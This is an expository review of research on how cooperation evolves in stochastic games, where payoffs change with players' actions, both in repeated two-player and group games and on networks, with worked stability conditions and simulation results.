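In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018) studied repeated meetings with changing payoffs, using the theory of stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A stochastic game has several payoff tables. A transition rule sets the probability of each table being used in the next round, based on the current table and the players' actions. The game is called stochastic even when the rule involves no chance. Hilbe and colleagues mainly study memory-one strategies, in which a player considers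 only the current table and what both players did in the last round.

| Strategy | When its user cooperates |
|---|---|
| Always defect | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | After the partner cooperated |
| Grim | Only after both cooperated |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | After both did the same thing |

A player who uses win-stay, lose-shift repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. In a donation game, a result is good if the partner cooperated. The player therefore keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation and switches to cooperation after mutual defection.

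### What one defection costs

The main example has two donation games with the same cost c and benefits b₁ > b₂. Players play the richer game next if both cooperate, and the poorer one if either defects. Let c = 1, b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.2. Suppose two players who use win-stay, lose-shift are cooperating in the richer game, and one of them defects once and then returns to the strategy.

| Round | What happens | Defector's payoff | Payoff without the defection | Difference |
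|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One player defects in the richer game | 1.8 | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| 2 | Both defect in the poorer game | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | Both cooperate in the poorer game | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 4 onward | Both cooperate in the richer game | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both players defect in round 2 because their last actions differed. They cooperate again in round 3, but they are still in the poorer game because they both defected in round 2. Overall, the defector loses 0.4.

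In general, the defector saves c, then loses b₁ − c through the partner's response and b₁ − b₂ through the change of game. Defecting doesn't pay if

(b₁ − c) + (b₁ − b₂) ≥ c,

which is the same as 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. In the example, the partner's response costs 0.8 and the change of game costs 0.6. Neither would outweigh the gain of 1 alone, but together they do. In a fixed game only the partner's response remains, so the condition is b ≥ 2c, and win-stay, lose-shift is unstable at both 1.8 and 1.2. For this strategy's stability, the changing game is equivalent to a fixed game with a benefit of 2b₁ − b₂, or 2.4. The averaged game could never have a benefit above 1.8.

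A player could also deviate at other times. Defecting in round 3 brings the same gain and losses, while cooperating in round 2 lowers the player's payoff by c and delays the recovery. Hilbe and colleagues use a standard theorem to show that if no single deviation pays, a longer series of deviations doesn't either. For example, a player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift receives 1.2 every second round and nothing in between, which averages 0.6, less than the 0.8 from cooperating.

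If another round follows only with probability δ, the condition becomes

δ(b₁ − c) + δ²(b₁ − b₂) ≥ c.

In the example, δ must be at least 0.79. (The supplement to Hilbe and colleagues' paper prints a factor of 1 − δ in the corresponding formula, where the algebra gives 1 + δ.)

### From defection to cooperation

Always defecting is stable too, since a lone cooperator among defectors gives up payoff and gets nothing back. To see which strategy evolves, Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who chose among the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and made the wrong move by mistake 0.1 per cent of the time. For each pair of strategies, play follows a Markov chain whose eight states combine the current game with the two players' actions, and its stationary distribution gives the average payoffs. Players then updated their strategies by pairwise comparison with selection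 strength 1, and occasionally tried a random strategy.

With c = 1, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.2, the population quickly approached full cooperation in the changing game and mostly defected in either game alone. In a fixed game, b₁ = 2 is at the limit of stability for win-stay, lose-shift, but the result doesn't depend on that choice. Exact calculations for rare mutations showed a clear advantage for the changing game when b₁ was between about 1.5 and 2.5. Below this range, cooperation failed with or without switching, and above it, the richer game alone was enough to sustain cooperation.

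Hilbe and colleagues also measured how long each strategy lasted, with b₁ = 1.9 and b₂ = 1.4. A population that always defected withstood about 200 mutants on average before one took over, usually one that played something like tit-for-tat. A population using win-stay, lose-shift withstood about 930 mutants.

The changing game had less of an advantage in shorter relationships. When the expected length was between 10 and 100 rounds, substantial cooperation also evolved in both fixed games, mostly through Grim. One mistake between two Grim players ends their cooperation for good, so the strategy works only if the relationship is likely to end before a mistake happens. Win-stay, lose-shift lets players recover from mistakes, which matters more in long relationships.

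### Which transition rules help?

The same calculation works for other transition rules. Let B_CC be the expected benefit in the round after mutual cooperation, and B_DD the expected benefit after mutual defection. Without discounting, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if

2B_CC − B_DD ≥ 2c.

The game that follows a lone defection doesn't matter, because both players then defect and earn nothing in either game. With the earlier payoffs, the left-hand side must be at least 2:

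| Game after mutual cooperation | Game after mutual defection | 2B_CC − B_DD | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | Poorer | 2.4 | Stable |
| Richer | Richer | 1.8 | Unstable |
| Poorer | Poorer | 1.2 | Unstable |
| Poorer | Richer | 0.6 | Unstable |

Each row covers two rules because a lone defection can lead to either game. Hilbe and colleagues calculated the outcome under all eight rules, with b₁ = 2. Players spent most of the time in the richer game under six of them, but cooperated at high rates only under the two in the top row. Under the other four of those six, mutual defection led to the richer game, where two defectors still earned nothing.

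A transition rule can also make stable cooperation impossible. In another of Hilbe and colleagues' examples, the first player to defect while the other cooperates receives b in every later round, and the other loses c, whatever either of them does. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, although a fixed prisoner's dilemma with enough rounds would allow cooperation.

Some delay in returning to the richer game can help. Suppose that mutual cooperation in the poorer game leads back to the richer one only with probability q in each round. After a defection, the players spend an average of 1/q rounds cooperating in the poorer game, so each loses (b₁ − b₂)/q from the change of game. With b₁ = 1.9, b₂ = 1.4 and q = 0.25, a defection in the richer game loses 2.9 in total, compared with 1.4 when q = 1. Hilbe and colleagues found the highest payoffs at an intermediate q. When q is close to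 zero, one mistake traps the pair in the poorer game, where the benefit is too low for win-stay, lose-shift. At q = 0, a population using that strategy withstood only 24 mutants on average.

A time-out after any defection can make even unconditional cooperation stable. If players earn nothing during the time-out and it ends with probability q in each round, a defector saves c but loses b − c for an average of 1/q rounds. Unconditional cooperation is therefore stable if q ≤ (b − c)/c. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the average time-out must last at least two rounds. Very long time-outs reduce everyone's payoff, however, because accidental defections also trigger them.

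### Groups of four

In the public goods version, each of four players can pay 1 into a pool. A factor r multiplies the pool, and the players share it equally. A contributor gets back only r/4 of the 1 they paid, so a player gains 1 − r/4 by defecting. If all four contribute, each earns r − 1. The group plays the richer game, with factor r₁, after a round in which all four contributed, and the poorer game, with factor r₂, after any other round.

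Players who use win-stay, lose-shift now cooperate if all four did the same thing in the last round. The temptation to defect is larger in the poorer game, so the condition for stability is

(r₁ − 1) + (r₁ − r₂) ≥ 1 − r₂/4.

When r₂ = 1.2, this requires r₁ to be at least 1.45, whereas a fixed game needs a factor of 1.6. Hilbe and colleagues simulated r₁ = 1.6 and r₂ = 1.2 with a selection strength of 10 and again found high cooperation only in the changing game.

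They also compared how sharply the factor should fall as the number of defectors rises. In the table, the factors apply to the next round:

| Feedback | No defectors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
| Gradual | 1.6 | 1.45 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Delayed | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
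| None | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 15% | 0.09 |

Players earned the most under immediate feedback, even though its factors are never higher than those in the other rows. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable under the first three kinds of feedback, but a player who always defects earns the least against it when the factor drops immediately.

### Snowdrift games and stag hunts

Most of these results concern two prisoner's dilemmas. Hilbe and colleagues also let the first game be any of the four types, with R = 1, P = 0 and varying S and T. The second game remained a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 1. High cooperation evolved only if mutual cooperation led to the first game. Players nearly always cooperated under those rules when the first game was a stag hunt or a harmony game.

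If the first game is a prisoner's dilemma with temptation payoff T, and mutual defection leads to the second game, a defector gains T − 1, then loses 1 through the partner's response and 0.8 through the change of game. Win-stay, lose-shift can therefore resist defection for T up to 2.8, compared with 2 if the first game never changes.

When the first game was a snowdrift game, players sometimes learned to take turns cooperating, provided that one cooperator was enough to keep them in that game. Taking turns gives each player an average payoff of (S + T)/2 per round, which is more than they would get from mutual cooperation if S + T is greater than 2.

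Players moved back and forth between the games only when mutual cooperation led to the second game and mutual defection led to the first. For some payoffs, they cooperated in the first game and defected in the second. Hilbe and colleagues compare this to the oscillating tragedy of the commons, but here the pattern could also happen when the first game was a stag hunt, as long as S was not too low.

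### Does it help to know which game is being played?

A player may not know the current state of a shared resource. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compared populations that could respond to the current game with populations that could respond only to the last round's actions. Informed players had 256 possible memory-one strategies, and uninformed players had 16. The main simulations used b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3, c = 1, 100 players, an error rate of 1 per cent and selection strength 10.

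In one example, any defection in the richer game moves the players to the poorer game for one round, after which they return to the richer game regardless of what they do. Informed players mostly cooperated, while uninformed players mostly defected. Win-stay, lose-shift fails without information because the players are back in the richer game by the time they cooperate again, so a defector gains 1 and loses only 0.8.

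Informed players can make the response to a defection last longer. They both defect in the poorer game and again in the richer game, which returns them to the poorer one. They then cooperate there before resuming cooperation in the richer game. The original defector now loses 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1. Defecting is more tempting in the poorer game, when the players are about to resume cooperation, but it gains 1 and loses 1.3, so the strategy is still stable.

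Kleshnina and colleagues then changed one part of the rule so that players stayed in the poorer game if both defected there. Uninformed players cooperated slightly more than informed ones under the new rule. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable under this rule even if players don't know which game they are in. Informed players could drift to strategies that differed from it only in rarely used responses, and some of those strategies were vulnerable to defectors.

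Across all 64 deterministic rules for two games, the effect of information depended on the strength of selection. With weak selection, information made no difference under 32 rules, increased cooperation under 16 and reduced it under 16. Kleshnina and colleagues found that, where information mattered, it increased cooperation if mutual cooperation kept the players in the same game in more of the two games than mutual defection did, and reduced cooperation if it did so in fewer.

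When selection was stronger, information made no difference under 21 rules and helped under most of the others. Not having information gave a sizeable advantage under only two deterministic rules, both of which let win-stay, lose-shift work without it.

Ignorance can also help when recovery depends on chance. Kleshnina and colleagues examined the earlier rule in which mutual cooperation restores the richer game with probability q. At q = 0.2 and strong selection, uninformed players almost always used win-stay, lose-shift. Informed players often adopted an "ambitious" version, defecting after mutual cooperation if they were still in the poorer game. This version does better against ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, but once it is common, less cooperative strategies can invade. Under weak selection, the advantage of ignorance is 3q(1 − q)/[64(1 + q)], at most about 0.8 percentage points.

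### Taking turns, learning and inference

Many animals take turns helping each other, as when vampire bats share blood. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) modelled players who alternate. Cooperation had a benefit of 2 in the richer game and 1.5 in the poorer one, with a cost of 1. In populations of 50, players cooperated 48 per cent of the time when the game could change, 28 per cent in the richer game alone and 13 per cent in the poorer game alone. Players who took turns usually cooperated less than players who moved simultaneously. The exception was a rule under which a defection on the latest turn always led to the poorer game, while cooperation after an earlier defection had a low or moderate chance of restoring the richer one.

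Sun and colleagues also proved that if the two benefits differ by at least c, any strategy that continues mutual cooperation in the richer game is stable when both players use it. A defector saves c, but the partner's next cooperative act is worth at least c less to the defector. The change of game therefore deters defection even if the partner never retaliates.

A similar threshold appears when players learn from their own experience instead of copying others. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their estimates of how much each action will earn over time. Their agents could see the current game but not what the partner had done. If mutual cooperation leads to the richer game and any defection leads to the poorer one, cooperating in both games is stable when

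γ(b₁ − b₂) > c,

where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to the present one. With benefits of 1.8 and 1.2, the difference is only 0.6, so this kind of cooperation fails. Win-stay, lose-shift can still succeed there because it adds the partner's response to the cost of defecting. Players with unconditional strategies can also benefit from changing games on a network, where Su and colleagues found that game transitions lower the critical benefit-to-cost ratio.

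Players could use more of their history than the last round. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies a player who infers the partner's strategy from all their past moves and then imitates it. When only mutual cooperation led to the richer game, this strategy did better than 10 of the 16 simplest strategies that respond to the partner's last move. It also raised cooperation in evolving populations from which Patra and colleagues had removed every strategy that used tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation in the richer game. Some of the removed strategies can invade the inferring players, who sometimes defect against each other, so the result doesn't show that inference would help in a full mix of strategies.

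For repeated games more generally, *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that longer memories promote cooperation more than shorter ones. Models in which players remember only one round may therefore understate how much cooperation can evolve.

### When the payoffs evolve too

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, report a much less favourable result for repeated play. In their model, payoffs evolve alongside strategies, and a larger benefit from cooperation comes with a larger cost. Cooperation often collapses as the benefits rise, and the population's average payoff can fall even while the reward for mutual cooperation grows.

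The stability condition for win-stay, lose-shift in a fixed game shows how this can happen. Suppose b rises from 3 to 6 and c rises from 1 to 3.5. The reward for mutual cooperation increases from 2 to 2.5, but the gain from defecting increases from 1 to 3.5. The strategy is no longer stable because b is now less than 2c, and a population that falls into defection does not receive the larger reward.

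The two models differ in how a defection affects later payoffs. In Hilbe and colleagues' main example, a player who defects plays the poorer game in the next round. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, payoffs change through mutation and selection over many generations, so defecting doesn't immediately reduce the benefit available to the defector. Depending on how costs rise with benefits, the population may also evolve out of the prisoner's dilemma and towards a snowdrift game or a stag hunt.

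## When do game changes between linked partners favour cooperation on a network?

Players who remember the last round can stop cooperating with a partner who defects. On a network, cooperation can spread even without this response, when every player either always cooperates or always defects. Offspring and imitators end up next to the players they copy, so cooperators tend to have cooperators as neighbours. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) calculates when this clustering is enough for selection to favour cooperation in a fixed game. Su and colleagues extended the calculation to links whose games change with the partners' actions.

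### A ring of players

In both models, N players occupy the nodes of a network. Each player plays a separate game with each of its k neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Its fitness is 1 − δ + δ × total payoff. The main results are for death-birth updating, in which the neighbours of a dead player compete to fill its place.

The simplest case is a ring, where each player has k = 2 neighbours. The descendants of one cooperator always form an unbroken row, so only its two ends can move. Suppose the players play a donation game and the defector just beyond one end dies. The cooperator beside the gap has one cooperating neighbour and one defecting neighbour (the dead player), so it earns b − 2c. The defector on the other side has only defecting neighbours and earns nothing. If the cooperator at the end of the row dies instead, the cooperator beside the gap earns 2b − 2c and the defector earns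 b. In both cases the cooperator earns b − 2c more than the defector, so in a large population selection favours cooperation if b/c > 2.

### Pair approximation

When each player has three or more neighbours, a cluster of cooperators can break into pieces of many shapes, and tracking them all exactly is rarely practical. Pair approximation tracks only the share of cooperators, x, and the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, q(C|C). It treats the strategies of a player's neighbours as independent of one another, given the player's own strategy.

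Take δ = 0 first, so that payoffs have no effect. The number of links between two cooperators rises when a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector and falls when a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator. The average gain is proportional to 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D), where q(C|D) is the probability that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates. The average loss is proportional to (k − 1)q(C|C), with the same constant. They balance when

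q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

Counting the mixed links from the cooperators' side must give the same number as counting them from the defectors' side, so x[1 − q(C|C)] = (1 − x)q(C|D). Combining the two equations gives

q(C|C) = x(k − 2)/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

When each player has four neighbours (k = 4) and half the population cooperates, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's. Even when cooperators are very rare, about a third of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate.

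This formula can still be used when payoffs matter, as long as selection is weak. Births and deaths change q(C|C) even without selection, whereas the average change in x is proportional to δ. The neighbourhoods therefore settle into the pattern above long before selection has moved x far.

Now let a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place. The cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours and receives b from each cooperator among the k − 1 neighbours other than the dead player. The defector pays nothing and receives b from each cooperator among its own k − 1. The benefit from the dead player cancels because both competitors received it or neither did. According to the first equation, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, so its payoff advantage is b − kc. Selection favours cooperation if

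b/c > k.

Ohtsuki and colleagues compare this with Hamilton's rule for relatives, b/c > 1/r, where r is relatedness. Having fewer neighbours has the same effect as closer relatedness.

### Diffusion approximation

The payoff advantage gives the average direction of change, but a fixation probability also depends on chance. At each step, x rises by 1/N, falls by 1/N or stays the same. With the pair formula for q(C|C), the mean and variance of the change for any payoff table are

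m(x) = δ(k − 2)x(1 − x)(αx + β)/[k(k − 1)N],

v(x) = 2(k − 2)x(1 − x)/[(k − 1)N²],

where

α = (k + 1)(k − 2)(R − S − T + P),

β = (k + 1)R + (k² − k − 1)S − T − (k² − 1)P.

The diffusion approximation replaces these small jumps by a continuous random process with the same mean and variance. Let φ(y) be the probability that cooperators take over from a starting share y. It must equal the average of the same probability one step later, which for small steps gives

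m(y)φ′(y) + ½v(y)φ″(y) = 0,

with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. When selection is weak, the solution is

φ(y) ≈ y + (δN/6k)y(1 − y)[α(1 + y) + 3β].

A single cooperator starts at y = 1/N. In a large population, its chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if α + 3β is positive, or

(k + 1)²R + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T + (2k² + k − 1)P.

When k is large but still much smaller than N, the condition becomes the one-third rule, R + 2S > T + 2P. In the donation game, α is zero and β is k(b − kc), so the condition reduces to b/c > k for every k. The fixation probability is then about 1/N + δ(b − kc)/2.

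The other test, whether ρ_C exceeds ρ_D, requires α + 2β to be positive. That simplifies to

(k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P.

In a large mixed population, the condition is R + S > T + P. On a network, the condition weights R and P, the payoffs between players with the same strategy, by σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), which Nowak and colleagues call the structure coefficient. It is 5/3 for four neighbours and close to 1 for a hundred. In the donation game, this test also gives b/c > k, but the two tests can disagree for other payoff tables.

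### How accurate is the rule?

The derivation assumes that N is much larger than k, that every player has k neighbours and that the network has no loops. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule in populations of 100 and 500 with δ = 0.01, using a million runs to estimate each fixation probability. The results were close to the rule on rings, lattices and random regular networks (in which everyone has k neighbours but the links are otherwise random). Cooperators needed a ratio somewhat above k, and the discrepancy was smaller in the larger populations.

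An exact calculation explains the discrepancy. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) derives the critical ratio for regular networks of finite size, which for a single cooperator is

k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

With ten neighbours each, this threshold is 12.25 in a population of 100 and 10.4 in a population of 500. It approaches k as the population grows. The derivation by pair approximation ignores loops, but b/c > k is also right for the donation game on a large lattice because loops don't appear in the formula. In more complicated games, ignoring loops can cause errors. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, combined the same two approximations for games among groups. Their simulations matched the predictions on rings and random regular networks but differed systematically from them on networks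 with many loops, such as lattices.

### A separate game on every link

Su and colleagues give each link its own donation game. The cost is always c, and the benefit is b₁ in the richer game and b₂ in the poorer one, with b₁ > b₂ > c. At each time step, all the players play with their neighbours, then one player dies and a neighbour's offspring fills the place. Each link then gets the richer game if both partners cooperated and the poorer one otherwise. The offspring takes over the dead player's links, including the games that resulted from the dead player's actions.

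A particular link loses one of its two players about once every N/2 steps, while its game updates at every step. In a large population, two cooperators therefore play the richer game almost all the time, and a cooperator and a defector play the poorer one. The average payoffs are as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | R = b₁ − c | S = −c |
| Defector earns | T = b₂ | P = 0 |

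This is the effective game. No link ever has this payoff table, because each link's current game is a donation game in which both kinds of player would receive the same benefit from a cooperator. Putting the effective payoffs into the condition for ρ_C > ρ_D gives (k + 1)(b₁ − c) − (k − 1)c > (k − 1)b₂, or

b₁/c > k − [(k − 1)/2](b₁ − b₂)/c.

With four neighbours and a cost c of 1, a gap of 0.9 between the benefits lowers the critical ratio b₁/c from 4 to 2.65. With 100 neighbours, a gap of 1 lowers it from 100 to 50.5. Su and colleagues cite a French high school where students had 36 contacts on average. If every student had exactly 36, a gap equal to the cost would lower the critical ratio from 36 to 18.5.

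The competition for an empty place shows why the gap matters more when players have more neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, which is worth b₁. It also receives b₁ instead of b₂ from each of its other cooperating neighbours. When half the population cooperates, it has (k − 1)/2 of these on average, counting the dead player if it cooperated. The cooperator's total advantage is therefore

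b₁ − kc + [(k − 1)/2](b₁ − b₂).

Setting this to zero gives the critical ratio. The comparison of ρ_C with ρ_D depends on the advantage averaged over all values of x, which equals its value at the halfway point because the advantage changes linearly with x.

Su and colleagues describe the required differences between the games as slight. A gap of 1 is only about 2 per cent of a benefit of 50.5, but it equals the full cost of cooperating. Even with this gap, a cooperative act must still be worth 50 times its cost.

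### When is the effective game a stag hunt?

In the effective game, fear is c and greed is c − (b₁ − b₂). If the gap is smaller than c, both are positive and the effective game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gap is larger than c, greed is negative and the game is a stag hunt. A large mixed population playing it would have a tipping point at

x* = c/(b₁ − b₂).

Selection can favour cooperation on a network before the effective game becomes a stag hunt. With k = 4 and a gap of 0.9, the effective game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators would disappear from a large mixed population. On the network, clustering adds to the effect of the changing games. The mean change in x is then positive only above a certain share of cooperators, as it would be in a stag hunt. That share is

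[k²c − kb₁ − (b₁ − b₂)]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)(b₁ − b₂)].

For c = 1, it falls as b₁ rises:

| b₁ | b₂ | Selection favours cooperators when they exceed | ρ_C > ρ_D? | ρ_C > 1/N? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.4 | 66% | No | No |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 43% | Yes | No |
| 3.2 | 2.3 | 26% | Yes | Yes |
| 3.8 | 2.9 | 0% | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. But both are less likely to succeed than a mutant whose strategy has no effect on fitness. For a cooperator to do better than such a mutant, the condition is

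b₁/c > k − [(k² − k + 1)/(3k)](b₁ − b₂)/c.

This raises the critical ratio from 2.65 to about 3.03 in the example with four neighbours, and from 50.5 to about 67 in the example with 100. Su and colleagues report the lower figures, which compare cooperators with defectors but don't show that cooperation is likely to arise from a single mutant.

Su and colleagues also describe the result with a different payoff table. It keeps T = b₁ and adds (b₁ − b₂)(k − 1)/(k + 1) to the reward for mutual cooperation, as though two cooperators produced an extra benefit together. This table gives the same threshold for ρ_C > ρ_D but a slightly different one for ρ_C > 1/N. Its payoffs are not the ones the players receive, and under death-birth updating it becomes a stag hunt at a larger value of b₁ − b₂.

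### Simulations

Su and colleagues simulated 500 players with four neighbours each, using c = 1, δ = 0.01 and a gap of 0.9. All links started with the richer game. They ran each setting a million times, ending each run when one strategy had taken over. ρ_C overtook ρ_D at a value of b₁ close to the predicted 2.65.

The correction for finite populations is small. In the donation game, a condition of the form σR + S > T + σP becomes b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), so σ can be calculated from the exact critical ratio for a fixed game. For N = 500 and k = 4, that ratio is 4.05, which raises the threshold with changing games from 2.65 to about 2.68.

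Selection in these simulations was not weak by every standard, since Nδ was 5. That is too large for the formula for φ(y), which requires Nδ to be small. The comparison between the two types is less demanding. In the diffusion approximation,

ρ_C/ρ_D = exp[δN(α + 2β)/(2k)],

so a larger N makes the ratio more extreme but doesn't change which type has the better chance. Only the effect of payoffs on each single replacement has to be small.

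Su and colleagues also added mutation, so that neither strategy could disappear for good, and counted cooperation as favoured if cooperators made up more than half the population on average. They tested three mutation rates, with the newcomer's strategy chosen at random in 5, 10 or 40 per cent of replacements. Changing games lowered the critical ratio at all three rates.

### Which changes of game help?

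The same method works for any number of games and for random transitions. For each pair of actions, the game on a link follows a Markov chain. If each chain has a single stationary distribution, Su and colleagues obtain the effective R by averaging the games' values of R over the distribution for two cooperators. They average S and T over the distribution for a cooperator and a defector, and P over the distribution for two defectors.

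If all the games are donation games with the same cost, only two averages matter. Let B_CC be the average benefit on links between two cooperators, and B_CD the average benefit on mixed links. Cooperation is favoured over defection if

(k + 1)B_CC − (k − 1)B_CD > 2kc.

Su and colleagues write the same condition as b₁/c > k − k′, where b₁ is the benefit in the richest game. The term k′ is the sum, over all the other games i, of ξ_i(b₁ − b_i)/c, with

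ξ_i = [(k − 1)/2]u_i(1) − [(k + 1)/2]u_i(2).

Here u_i(1) is the share of time that a mixed pair spends in game i, and u_i(2) is the share for two cooperators. The ξ's depend only on the number of neighbours and the transition rule, while the benefits and the cost enter separately.

With two games and no randomness, there are eight rules in which the next game depends only on the partners' actions. These rules give four thresholds, because two defectors earn nothing in either game, so the game that follows mutual defection makes no difference.

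| Game after mutual cooperation | Game after one partner defects | Critical b₁/c, k = 4, gap 0.9 | Critical b₁/c, k = 100, gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | Poorer | 2.65 | 50.5 |
| Richer | Richer | 4 | 100 |
| Poorer | Poorer | 4.9 | 101 |
| Poorer | Richer | 6.25 | 150.5 |

Only the rules in the first row make cooperation easier than it would be if everyone always played the richer game. Unlike with win-stay, lose-shift, the game played after a lone defection matters here, because cooperators keep helping neighbours who defect. The benefit on a link between a cooperator and a defector therefore determines how much the defector earns.

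The game can change probabilistically in response to the players' actions. Suppose the next game is the poorer one with probability p after mutual cooperation and q after one partner defects. Then ξ is (k − 1)q/2 − (k + 1)p/2, which is positive if q/p exceeds (k + 1)/(k − 1). With four neighbours, the threshold falls only if the poorer game is more than 5/3 times as likely after one partner defects as after mutual cooperation. With 100 neighbours, the poorer game need only be just over 2 per cent more likely, though the threshold then falls only slightly.

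If p = q, the switching is exogenous, and under death-birth updating the condition becomes b̄/c > k, where b̄ is the average benefit. Such switching can't help cooperation more than always playing the richer game would.

Slow transitions don't always matter either. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, mutual cooperation tends to lead to the best of three games, defection by one partner to the middle one and mutual defection to the worst. Each transition happens with probability p per step. The threshold is the same for every p above zero, because p affects how quickly a link reaches its long-run game but not which game that is.

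At p = 0, the games never change, so the starting conditions matter permanently. If some links start in the poorer game, the average benefit over all links must exceed kc for cooperation to be favoured. Even slight randomness in the transitions makes the starting shares irrelevant in the long run.

### Other rules for spreading strategies

Whether a network helps cooperation in a fixed donation game depends on who competes with whom. Under pairwise comparison, a player compares payoffs with a neighbour it has just played. When a cooperator and a defector compare, the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has, which is worth b. But the defector receives b from the cooperator, so the two benefits cancel and the cooperator is worse off by kc, however large b is.

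The same problem arises under birth-death updating, in which a player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under imitation updating, a player keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probability proportional to fitness. Cooperation can succeed under this rule, but only at a higher ratio than under death-birth updating.

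| Updating | Fixed donation game | Richer game only after mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b/c > k | b₁/c > k − [(k − 1)/2](b₁ − b₂)/c |
| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 | b₁/c > k + 2 − [(k + 1)/2](b₁ − b₂)/c |
| Pairwise comparison or birth-death | Never | b₁ − b₂ > 2c |

Under pairwise comparison, σ equals 1 on a large regular network, so the condition for ρ_C > ρ_D is R + S > T + P, as in a mixed population. In the effective game, this becomes b₁ − b₂ > 2c, which depends on the gap between the benefits but not on their absolute size or the number of neighbours. In a mixed population, the same condition puts the tipping point, c/(b₁ − b₂), below one half and makes cooperation risk-dominant. A gap of more than 2c is also sufficient for ρ_C > ρ_D under death-birth updating, for any number of neighbours.

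Su and colleagues tested the prediction with b₂ = 4 and c = 1, for which b₁ must exceed 6. Their simulations, again with 500 players who had four neighbours each, agreed with the prediction. When everyone played only the richer game, cooperators did worse than defectors at every benefit tested. Under pairwise comparison, a single cooperator's chance of taking over the population exceeds the neutral 1/N only if the gap between b₁ and b₂ is larger still, above 3kc/(k + 1), or 2.4c with four neighbours.

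### When only nearby games change

So far, every link could change its game at every step, which Su and colleagues call global transitions. If only a random fraction of links can change at each step, the thresholds stay the same in a large population, because each link still changes game many times before either of its players is replaced.

The result changes in the local version, where only the games of the players competing for the empty place update. Su and colleagues suggest that these players have the strongest reason to alter their surroundings. A newly mixed link may then stay in the richer game for some time, so the defector keeps receiving b₁.

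Under death-birth updating, (k − 1)/2 in the threshold is replaced by

(6k⁴ − 10k³ + 3k² + 6k + 2)/(12k³).

In the examples, the critical ratio rises from 2.65 to 2.86 with four neighbours, but only from 50.5 to 50.8 with 100. The rise is smaller with 100 because a dead player's k neighbours have about k² links in total, so a typical link updates roughly k times for each death at one of its ends. With many neighbours, the games therefore adjust quickly when the players' strategies change. Under pairwise comparison, only the links of the two players being compared update. A link then updates about twice for each time one of its players reconsiders, however many neighbours they have. The required gap rises from 2c to 2.32c with four neighbours and approaches 2.4c with many.

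Under local transitions, the game after mutual defection also has a small effect, because a link may still be in that game after a cooperator replaces one of the defectors. The speed of random transitions matters too. In the example with three games, the best value of p can be below 1, depending on the gaps between the benefits.

### Why separate games can rescue cooperation

When a large mixed population switches among prisoner's dilemmas together, no schedule can sustain cooperation, because cooperators and defectors always face the same payoff table. When each link has its own game, they can face different tables. Even in a mixed population without clustering, a cooperator in the effective game earns b₁x − c per partner and a defector earns b₂x. The cooperator therefore does better once x exceeds c/(b₁ − b₂), even though every link always has a prisoner's dilemma.

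A network alone is not enough to produce this effect. If all the links switched together between the two donation games, a cooperator competing for an empty place would have an average advantage of b₁ − kc or b₂ − kc, depending on the current game. If both were negative, selection would oppose cooperation at every step, whatever caused the switching.

Su and colleagues compare their mechanism to partner-fidelity feedback, in which helping a partner automatically brings more help in return. For example, certain fungi live inside grasses and produce compounds that protect the grass. A better-protected grass supplies the fungus with more nutrients, and neither has to recognise or punish a cheat.

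Players must keep the same partners, but they don't need to remember anything. A defector who replaces a cooperator receives b₁ from each cooperating neighbour for one step, and b₂ from then on. If partners changed at every step, mostly other players would end up in the poorer games that a defector caused.

The mechanism also works less well when cooperation has to evolve gradually. Su and colleagues consider players who cooperate with a fixed probability at each step. For two strategies with almost the same probability p, their formula implies that selection favours the more cooperative one if

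b₂ + (k + 2)p²(b₁ − b₂) > kc.

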